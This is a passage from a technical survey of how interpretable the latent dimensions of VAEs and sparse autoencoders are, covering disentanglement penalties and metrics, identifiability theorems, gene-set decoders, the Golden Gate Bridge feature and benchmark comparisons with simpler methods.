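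This pressure resembles PCA, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Rolínek and colleagues proved that, in the best solutions to a simplified version of the training problem, small changes in different latent dimensions alter the output in directions at right angles to one another. They also trained a β-VAE whose noise could tilt away from the latent axes. On dSprites, its disentanglement score averaged 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the standard β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder, although scores varied considerably between runs.

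The mechanism favours directions with unequal effects on the output, which may not match the factors people have in mind. When two factors have equal effects, as horizontal and vertical position roughly do in dSprites, it favours no particular pair of axes. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues separated horizontal from vertical position, but in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a participant found that two dimensions of an ordinary VAE moved the shape diagonally. A theorem shows that unlabelled data alone, without further assumptions, cannot guarantee in general that dimensions will match real factors.

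### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE: penalising only dependence

Raising β penalises several things at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the average penalty over a dataset is a sum of three terms:

average penalty = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between input and code, or how much information the code contains about the input. TC(z), the total correlation, measures how strongly the latent dimensions depend on one another across the dataset, and is zero if they are independent. The last term compares the overall distribution of each dimension, q(zⱼ), with the standard normal, p(zⱼ).

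A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that the extra weight on mutual information hurts reconstruction because it removes information about the input from the code. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds γ × TC(z). Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β, so the two losses are the same when β = 1 + γ. To estimate the total correlation, FactorVAE trains a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose dimensions come from different images, while β-TCVAE estimates it directly from small batches of data. Both gave a better trade-off between disentanglement and model accuracy than β-VAE.

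A low total correlation doesn't make a code readable. Kim and Mnih point out that total correlation is zero when every dimension has collapsed. Higgins and colleagues note that PCA and similar methods produce independent dimensions that generally don't match the real factors.

### Reading a dimension by moving it

Researchers usually find out what a dimension stands for by making a latent traversal. They encode an input, change one dimension of its code in steps, often from −3 to 3, hold the others fixed and decode each version. If a face turns from left to right and nothing else changes, they label the dimension "head direction". The decoder computes its output from the code, so the traversal is an intervention on the model, though the layers of the encoder and decoder remain opaque.

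Traversals are good at exposing failures. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a single blurred dot. The β-VAE used two dimensions for the dot's position, and traversing them moved the dot smoothly. The ordinary VAE spread the position over four dimensions, and at some points a small step made the dot jump or produced two dots.

A clean traversal is weaker evidence. It shows what one dimension does from one starting point, and the same dimension may behave differently for another face or when a second dimension has changed. It also doesn't show that the factor is absent from the other dimensions. *Inferring Planet and Disk Parameters from Protoplanetary Disk Images* (2025) shows a series of pictures in which the disk of dust around a young star gains rings and gaps, as it would with more planets, but the researchers had to adjust three latent dimensions together to produce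 it. A traversal can also include combinations that never occur in the data. One of Higgins and colleagues' β-VAEs drew an armchair on the round base of an office chair, though the dataset contained no such chair.

Ross and colleagues tested whether pictures of one dimension at a time help people tell a readable model from an unreadable one. Participants used either traversals or sets of example images to judge whether the value of a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. The results showed no clear difference between a model built from the true factors and a plain autoencoder. In interviews, participants said they matched pictures without trying to work out what the dimension meant.

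In a second task, participants moved sliders for all the dimensions to reproduce a target image. On dSprites, they completed 75 percent of attempts when the sliders controlled the true factors, 51 percent with a VAE's dimensions and 15 percent with a plain autoencoder's. Each figure comes from only 15 people, but the gap between 75 and 15 percent is large. The VAE's dimensions were therefore partly usable, and having people combine the dimensions revealed more than having them look at each one separately.

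### Two disentanglement scores

When researchers know the true factors, they can score a code without human judges. Chen and colleagues' mutual information gap (MIG) measures the share of uncertainty about a factor that each dimension removes, subtracts the second-highest share from the highest, and averages the result over all factors. If one dimension removes 70 percent of the uncertainty about size and the next best removes 20 percent, the gap for size is 0.5. The score is low if dimensions mix factors or if two dimensions carry the same factor. The second penalty can be too strict. Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE represented rotation with two dimensions that resembled a sine and a cosine. This is a sensible way to code an angle that returns to its starting point, but MIG would penalize it.

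*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to calculate disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). A separate model learns to predict each factor from the code, and its accuracy measures informativeness. A table records how important each dimension is for predicting each factor, with each factor's column adding up to 1. In this example, three dimensions code two factors.

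| Latent dimension | Importance for size | Importance for brightness | Disentanglement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

A dimension's disentanglement is 1 + Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is factor k's share of the dimension's row total and the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. Dimension 2 has shares of 1/6 and 5/6, so it scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The row total for each of the other two dimensions comes from a single factor, so both score 1. The overall disentanglement is the average of these scores, weighted by each dimension's row total divided by the number of factors, which gives 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.81.

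Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of dimensions as the base of the logarithm. Size scores 0.70 because it depends mostly on dimension 1. Brightness scores only 0.37 because it depends equally on two dimensions. The average is 0.54. The disentanglement score alone would not show that reading brightness requires two dimensions.

Scores can mislead in other ways. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE that ignored rotation but still scored 100 percent on Higgins and colleagues' original test, because the classifier could identify rotation by elimination. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial codes with known properties and found that DCI disentanglement can be perfect even when a code has lost nine of ten factors. The DCI disentanglement score can also be too low when the real factors are correlated, since the predictor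 may spread importance over several dimensions. Eastwood and colleagues note that a code in which every dimension mixes all the factors equally can be perfectly informative and still have a disentanglement of 0. Informativeness and completeness are therefore worth reporting alongside disentanglement.

### Checking a code against genetics and brain maps

Most scientific datasets don't come with a list of true factors, so researchers need outside evidence. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* (Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues, 2025) describes a VAE trained on more than a million electrocardiograms, each reduced to one typical heartbeat. The model used 20 of its 30 available latent dimensions. In the UK Biobank, a large health study not used for training, the reconstructed heartbeats had an average correlation of 0.95 with the originals.

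Some dimensions correlated strongly with measurements doctors already use. Dimension 1 had a correlation of 0.77 with the PQ interval, the time the electrical signal takes to travel from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. Dimension 9 had a correlation of 0.78 with the QT interval, the time the lower chambers take to activate and recover. But 13 of the 20 dimensions had no correlation above 0.3 with any of the 11 standard measurements, so interpreting them depended mainly on traversals.

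Genetic data provided a more independent check, because the VAE had never received any. In about 31,000 people, the latent dimensions were associated with 65 regions of the genome, and the standard measurements were associated with 51. Of these regions, 27 were found only with the latent dimensions and 13 only with the standard measurements. In a follow-up limited to 85 genes from the first analysis, dimension 1 was associated with rare variants of SCN5A. This gene has a well-established role in the heart's electrical activity, so the result fits the dimension's link to the PQ interval.

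Sieliwonczyk and colleagues also used a looser threshold to look for regions that nobody had linked to electrocardiograms. Of 46 candidates, six passed a test in about 19,000 other participants. Roughly one would have passed by chance alone, so most of the six are probably real.

These results are good evidence that the code contains real biology, but they don't show that each dimension corresponds to one biological cause. Many regions of the genome affected several uncorrelated dimensions. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues also chose β = 0.25 partly because its traversals looked best, so the readability of those pictures is not an independent result.

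In *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding*, Faremi, Visentin and Longo (2026) made a less demanding check on recordings of brain activity from ten people. Microstates are patterns of voltage across the scalp that last roughly a tenth of a second, and earlier research had established four standard classes. The model replaces the single standard normal distribution with a mixture of normal distributions, one for each cluster of codes, and decodes the centre of each cluster into a map of the scalp. With four clusters, the maps accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the recordings, by a measure that gives more weight to moments of strong activity.

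Faremi and colleagues judged the maps consistent with the known classes, mainly by how they looked in one participant. The absolute correlations between that participant's four maps ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. Because the model treats a map and its sign-reversed copy as the same state, at least two of the four clusters may represent nearly the same pattern.

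## Why latent dimensions need not match real factors, and what supervision adds

A VAE trained on unlabelled images sometimes learns a separate latent dimension for each of size, position and rotation. Training on the images alone cannot guarantee this, because another model whose dimensions mix these factors can fit the images equally well. Ruling out the mixed model requires a further assumption or extra information, which may be as little as a hundred labelled examples.

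### A rotation that leaves no trace in the data

Suppose a model draws discs from two independent numbers, size and brightness, which both follow the standard normal distribution. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u₁ = (size + brightness) / √2 and u₂ = (brightness − size) / √2.

| Disc | Size, brightness | u₁, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Large, average brightness | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
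| Average size, bright | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Large and bright | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Large and dark | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |

Each new number has a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For a rotated normal distribution, zero covariance means independence, so the new code has the same distribution as the old one. A second decoder can undo the rotation and then draw the disc as before. In this second model, raising u₁ makes the disc both larger and brighter, but the two models produce the same images equally often, so nobody can tell from the images alone which model produced them.

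Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If a model has at least two latent dimensions that are independent and have a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible ways to recode the latent values so that every new dimension depends on every old one and the overall distribution stays the same.

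The proof constructs such a code by turning each value into a percentile, turning the percentiles into standard normal values, rotating those, and then reversing the first two steps. For two numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair 0.84 and 0.50 becomes 1 and 0 as normal values, 0.71 and −0.71 after the rotation, and 0.76 and 0.24 after the reversal.

A training method that receives only the images gets the same input whichever model generated them. If its code matches the factors of one model, it must mix the factors of the other.

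The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a suitable architecture or loss can exploit. The independent noise in a standard VAE already gives some rotations of the latent space a higher loss than others. This helps only if the lower-loss rotations align the latent axes with the real factors, so success on one dataset does not guarantee success on another.

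### How much depended on the random seed

To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, two versions of DIP-VAE (which penalises correlations between dimensions) and AnnealedVAE (which gradually lets the code carry more information). They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colour, noise or patches of a painting, and three other image sets, one each of cars, toys and simple coloured shapes. All the models had the same network design and ten latent dimensions, and the researchers knew the true factors behind every image.

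The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over datasets and scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the other 41 percent came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently the best.

This matters more because people apparently could not recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the total training loss all had some correlation with the disentanglement scores, but the pattern was not reliable. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a dataset with known factors and using them elsewhere. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

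| Where the setting was chosen | Judged by the same score | Judged by a different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, different seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

A random choice would succeed at least half the time, so settings chosen on one dataset helped little on another. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added photographs of a robot arm and found similar results, with 59.6 and 52.7 percent in the bottom row.

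The penalties act on the noisy values sent to the decoder, and in the experiment, stronger penalties generally made these values less dependent on one another. But researchers usually read the means, without the noise. In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the means became more dependent as the penalty grew, so noise can evidently hide a correlation without removing it.

This is strong evidence about six related methods on simple images. It is weaker evidence about what other architectures could do, because Locatello and colleagues deliberately held the architecture fixed.

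### Restricting the decoder

Some responses to the theorem still use unlabelled data but restrict the decoder. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) studies decoders with orthogonal Jacobians, in which small changes to different latent dimensions change the output in perpendicular directions. It extends earlier proofs for narrower classes, such as decoders that locally preserve distances. Rolínek and colleagues had found that VAE decoders tend towards orthogonal Jacobians anyway.

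Orthogonality is not always sufficient, because it favours no particular axes when two factors have equally large effects. A proof therefore needs another condition, which the process that produced the real data must also satisfy. Unlabelled data may not show whether it does.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes whether repeated training runs arrive at nearly the same code from whether that code matches the real factors. The paper proves approximate agreement between runs for a broad class of models, including some autoencoders. Matching the real factors requires additional assumptions about how the data arose. Under those assumptions, the paper recommends applying independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, to the finished code. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a dimension matches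 its label, since every run could learn the same mixture of factors.

### An observed variable that changes the factors

Extra information can also rule out the rotated code. Suppose the discs come from two sessions. In the first, size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1, and in the second the variances are swapped. The two factors are independent within each session, but u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of −0.6 in the first and +0.6 in the second. These correlations cancel out when the sessions are combined. A model that is given each disc's session, and must keep its dimensions independent within each session, can therefore rule out the rotated code.

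Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, developed a general form of this approach. They trained a classifier to distinguish real combinations of data and auxiliary variable from combinations with a random value of the variable. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built it into a VAE. Their model, iVAE, replaces the fixed standard normal distribution with one that depends on an observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording:

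p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × p(z₂ | u) × …

The guarantee assumes that the latent dimensions are independent once u is known, that different codes give different outputs before noise is added, and that the distributions belong to a broad but specified family. With n dimensions and k changeable parameters for each, u must also have at least nk + 1 values that change the dimensions in sufficiently different ways. For example, five dimensions with changing means and variances require 11 values. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

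Under these conditions, the model recovers the true dimensions up to a linear mixture and a separate, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each dimension. In most cases it can also undo the mixture, leaving only the order of the dimensions and these separate transformations undetermined. An important exception is a normal distribution in which u changes only the means. Rotated dimensions then remain independent for every value of u, so the model again cannot distinguish them from the true ones.

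Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial signals with five sources and 40 time segments, which they generated to satisfy the method's assumptions. The recovered dimensions had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. The researchers later found an error and withdrew their claim that the proof also covers discrete data.

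### Pairs of inputs that share factors

Two neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few respects. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analysed when the factors can be separated using pairs like these or other weak signals, such as which of two images ranks higher on some factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) then proved that knowing how many factors differ within each pair can be enough, without knowing which ones.

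If two discs differ only in size, a code with separate dimensions changes in one dimension, while the rotated code changes in both u₁ and u₂ and so breaks the rule that one factor differs. The proof assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, reversible relation between factors and images. It also requires that, for every factor, there is some chance of drawing two pairs where it is the only factor unchanged within both pairs. If size and brightness always changed together, no number of pairs could separate them.

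In practice, the method estimates which factors differ. It encodes both images, measures how far apart the two codes are in each dimension, and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest distances. With distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55. The first three dimensions fall below the threshold, so the model averages them across the two images, and only the fourth can represent how the images differ.

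Locatello and colleagues compared this method with 9,000 unsupervised models on five datasets. It consistently scored better on disentanglement, and its reconstruction error could be used to identify good runs without labels. It worked better when fewer factors changed. An older method that requires information about which factors changed did worse when that information was incomplete. The researchers made all the pairs by sampling from known factors and left tests on data with unobserved factors to future work.

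### A hundred labels

The most direct remedy is to label some examples. The impossibility theorem then does not apply, because the training data include values of the factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained over 52,000 models to find out how many labels are needed.

In their first approach, Locatello and colleagues trained groups of 36 models without labels, using different settings and seeds, then scored each model on 100 or 1,000 labelled images. Even with 100 images, which is 0.01 percent of dSprites, two of the standard disentanglement scores generally ranked the models much as a test on 10,000 images did. Coarse labels with at most five values per factor worked about as well as exact ones. Replacing 10 percent of the labels with random values did little harm, and labelling only two of the factors did somewhat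 more harm. They advise labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely.

Their second approach added the labels to the training loss. With as few as 100 labelled examples, this gave better disentanglement than using the labels only to choose a model. It also adds less supervision than it may seem, since many researchers who want to avoid supervision already inspect traversals to choose a run, which is an undeclared form of labelling. Both approaches require someone to name the factors in advance, so they are less useful to a scientist who hopes the code will reveal factors nobody has thought of.

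### When the real factors are correlated

Most of these results assume that the real factors vary independently, as they do in dSprites by design. But in other data, factors can be correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. Suppose height and foot length, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum (overall size) and difference (proportions), each divided by √2, are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. A VAE trained to make its dimensions independent will therefore tend to encode size and proportions rather than height and foot length.

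Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that the training objective itself favors mixing correlated factors. If the model's latent dimensions are independent and the real factors are not, a model that reproduces the data perfectly must mix the factors. For example, height and foot size are correlated, so a disentangled model that sampled them independently would generate very tall people with tiny feet too often. The disentangled code is therefore a worse solution than the mixed one for correlated factors, whereas for independent factors it is one of many equally good solutions.

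Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on datasets in which they had correlated pairs of factors. In one set of 180 models, object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even the model with the best DCI disentanglement score had two dimensions that mixed these factors. One followed the main trend, in which both factors rise together, and the other followed smaller departures from it. Using a few labels after training, or pairs of related images during training, could separate the factors.

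*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that minimising the mutual information between parts of a code to make them independent can fail even when every factor has a label, because accurate codes for correlated factors must themselves be correlated. The paper proposes conditional independence instead. For example, the codes for height and foot length may be correlated, but once the true height is known, the height code should give no further information about foot length.

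### Dimensions tied to known sets of genes

Biologists can sometimes fix the meaning of a latent dimension through the wiring of the decoder. They have long lists of genes that work together, for instance in the response to a virus or in cell division. Two VAEs for measurements of gene activity in single cells, VEGA (Seninge and colleagues, 2021) and expiMap (Lotfollahi and colleagues, 2023), assign each of these gene sets a latent dimension. The decoder is a single linear layer in which a dimension connects only to the genes in its set:

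predicted activity of gene g = b_g + Σₖ m_gk w_gk zₖ.

Here m_gk is 1 if gene g belongs to set k and 0 otherwise, w_gk is a weight learned in training, and b_g is a constant. Suppose the antiviral dimension has a weight of 2 for the gene ISG15. Raising that dimension by 1 raises the decoder's output for ISG15 by 2 and does not change its output for a gene that belongs only to the cell-division set. A biologist can then see which gene sets account for the difference between two cells, and how much each gene contributes. The encoder that computes the dimensions is still an ordinary opaque network.

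The wiring also blocks the rotation. If the antiviral and cell-division dimensions were mixed, a gene found only in the antiviral set would need connections to both, but the decoder connects it only to the antiviral dimension. This constraint weakens as the sets overlap more. If two sets are identical, their dimensions can be rotated freely, so the division of activity between them is arbitrary. If two sets differ by only a few genes, separating their dimensions depends on those genes, and noise in their measurements can shift activity from one dimension to the other.

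If a list includes a gene that doesn't belong, training can bring that gene's weight close to zero. But if a list omits a gene that does belong, the model either predicts it badly or accounts for it through another set that contains it, which makes that set look more active than it is. VEGA can add unrestricted dimensions for variation that no list covers. expiMap can also add genes to a set, with a penalty for each addition, and switch off sets that contribute little. These options make the model less dependent on the lists, but unrestricted dimensions can also capture activity that should be attributed to a named set.

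Even with correct gene lists, the name of a dimension is a hypothesis. The decoder determines which genes the dimension affects, but the dimension tracks whatever makes those genes vary together in the data. If a technical difference between two batches of cells affected the antiviral genes, that difference could appear as an antiviral response.

### Whether disentanglement is useful

Researchers have often argued that a disentangled code should let a later model learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes of their unsupervised models. They divided each classifier's accuracy with 100 training examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. On dSprites, better-disentangled codes did give higher accuracy, but this may be because they contained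 more information about the factors. Few of the models were well disentangled, which also limited the test.

The models trained on pairs gave more favourable results. In one test, Locatello and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which one irrelevant factor never varied, then tested it on data in which that factor took other values. For example, they trained it on red shapes and tested it on shapes of every other colour. The classifier tended to be more accurate when the codes had higher disentanglement scores. More disentangled codes also tended to give predictions that depended less on a sensitive factor. They helped with visual puzzles when training examples were scarce, but this advantage disappeared with more training data. All these results are correlations among models.

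Fewer studies have tested whether people understand disentangled codes better. Results from Ross and colleagues' slider task support the idea that people find latent dimensions easier to understand when they match real factors, at least for simple images whose factors have familiar names.

Most VAEs outside image research have to handle tables of mixed data, such as a person's age, occupation and income. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of VAE on four such tables and on dSprites, with three runs of each. They moved each latent dimension through its usual range and measured the average change in the output. The β-VAE, with β = 4, did much worse on the tables.

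| Dataset | Effect of a dimension, standard VAE | Effect, β-VAE | Reconstruction error, standard VAE | Error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On the income data, changing a dimension of the β-VAE had almost no effect on the output, so the dimensions could not be interpreted. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of feature types, some of which carry much more information than others. The number of inputs may also have contributed. If the loss sums the error over all inputs, as is common, the error from 4,096 pixels counts far more against the same penalty than the error from the 11 columns of the wine table. A smaller β might have prevented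 the collapse, but the study used only one setting per method.

Dimensions were also less specialised on the tables. Modularity, which is 1 when each dimension responds to a single group of features, averaged 0.092 on the tables and 0.125 on dSprites. That is a drop of about a quarter, although the paper's abstract gives it as roughly half. β-VAE was an exception, with higher modularity on the tables. Roy and colleagues suggest that correlated columns are responsible, which would fit the findings of Träuble and colleagues. The study used only one image dataset, which was artificial, so it cannot separate the effect of tables from the effect of correlation.

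Across all 75 models, neither modularity nor the mutual information gap correlated significantly with how well a simple classifier could use the codes. So even if a value of β and a disentanglement score work on dSprites, they give little reason to trust the dimensions of a VAE trained on patient records or bank accounts.

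## Sparse autoencoders and codebooks added to a trained model

Unlike a VAE, which compresses each input into a short code, a sparse autoencoder turns another network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry in the list stands for one recognisable thing. The other network doesn't need the autoencoder to run, so a sparse autoencoder is usually a post-hoc tool. Codebook features and CoCoMix, two designs for language models, make a similar code part of the computation that produces the output.

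### A wide layer with few active units

Barez and colleagues note that the method descends from decades of work on sparse coding. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward network has 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition causes such mixtures, the layer holds more features than neurons. The researchers therefore trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 latent units, which they called features, and studied a version with 4,096 in detail.

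Let x be the list of activations at one position in a text. In the version that Anthropic later used on a larger model, the encoder computes the activation of each feature i as

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction dᵢ per feature:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training sets all the weights, directions and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature. It includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ.

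Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. But the penalty also lowers that feature's strength. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5, where the penalty is 0.5 lower than at 5 and the error is only 0.25 higher.

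In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the encoder to reduce such side effects. Other sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest activations (TopK) or set activations below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU).

Bricken and colleagues first tried to make the language model itself sparse, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That ruled out superposition, but neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simple example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word, shows why. If the neuron responds to one situation, the model predicts that word correctly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two, the model always guesses between two words, and the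 loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to predict words can therefore favor neurons that respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder trains on squared reconstruction error, which doesn't necessarily create this incentive.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

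One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks activated it more weakly. A second language model graded about 1,000 examples and judged all those with strong activations highly consistent with the label. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It was the most active feature on average when the researchers entered the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages.

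Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the feature affects behaviour by fixing its activation at ten times its usual maximum. Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the label fits both what activates the feature and what it does, though we can't infer much from such an extreme setting about the feature's effect at ordinary strengths. The researchers picked this feature partly because it was easy to interpret. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept comes up, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

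### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gao and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder only approximates a network's activations. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction passes this error on to every later layer and changes the network's output.

Explained variance doesn't measure how much the reconstruction changes the model's output, because a small part of the activations may affect the output a lot. To measure this, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction, record how much the model's prediction loss rises, and compare that with the rise when they set the activations to zero.

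In steering experiments, researchers usually avoid the problem by adding the error back. To fix feature i at a value α, they pass on

x̂ + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ + (x − x̂) = x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ.

If α equals the feature's current activation, the model behaves exactly as before. But the model still uses the part of x that the features don't account for, and nobody has interpreted that part.

Adding features to an autoencoder improves its coverage only gradually. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 percent of them. Roughly 65 percent of that autoencoder's features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Autoencoders of any size also have another limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

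A sparse autoencoder can also guide permanent changes to a network without becoming part of it. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used the directions of an autoencoder's features to choose which final-layer weights of an image classifier to shrink. Suppressing a "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left other classes almost unaffected. Two other editing methods did about as well, and one of them didn't use the autoencoder.

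### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder has the same wide, sparse hidden layer, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input. Training minimises ‖F(x) − T(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where F is the feed-forward network, T is the transcoder and x is the input to both.

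Transcoders make it easier to follow a computation through several layers. Suppose a feature in an early transcoder adds a direction d to the residual stream, and a feature in a later transcoder reads the stream with weights w. Along the direct path between them, the early feature contributes its activation times w · d to the later one. With ordinary feed-forward networks, the same path would run through hundreds or thousands of neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) concludes that transcoders are the better of the two for interpretability. However, a transcoder only imitates a layer, and it can match the layer's output while computing it in a different way.

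### Simple methods that did better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of detecting a concept in a text and of making a model write about it, using 500 concepts. The comparison used two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 and public autoencoders whose features were already labeled. Each concept had 144 training examples. A separate language model wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the rest. The test set included harder cases, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

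The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model graded whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
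| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation for texts with a concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It outperformed the autoencoders on both tasks, even though the list of concepts came from the autoencoders' labels.

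Much of the failure at detection came from poorly labelled features. Choosing the feature with the training examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed but had a different label. This doesn't make the method useful for detection, because someone with labelled examples can use difference in means directly. Choosing features this way also didn't improve steering. The high score for word counts suggests that many test texts were easy to classify from their vocabulary.

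Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the steering result was unfair to autoencoders. They labelled features of the larger Gemma model by matching the features' activations to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best-matched features came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting. Part of the gain came from simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also kept only the 50 best matches per site, so their result shows that some features steer well but is weaker evidence about a typical one.

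In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They tested their detectors on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They had expected a detector built on a few readable features to rely less on accidental patterns in the training data, but the autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

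In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at tasks where the features had seemed promising, such as finding misleading correlations and spotting poor-quality data. Simple methods achieved similar results on these tasks too.

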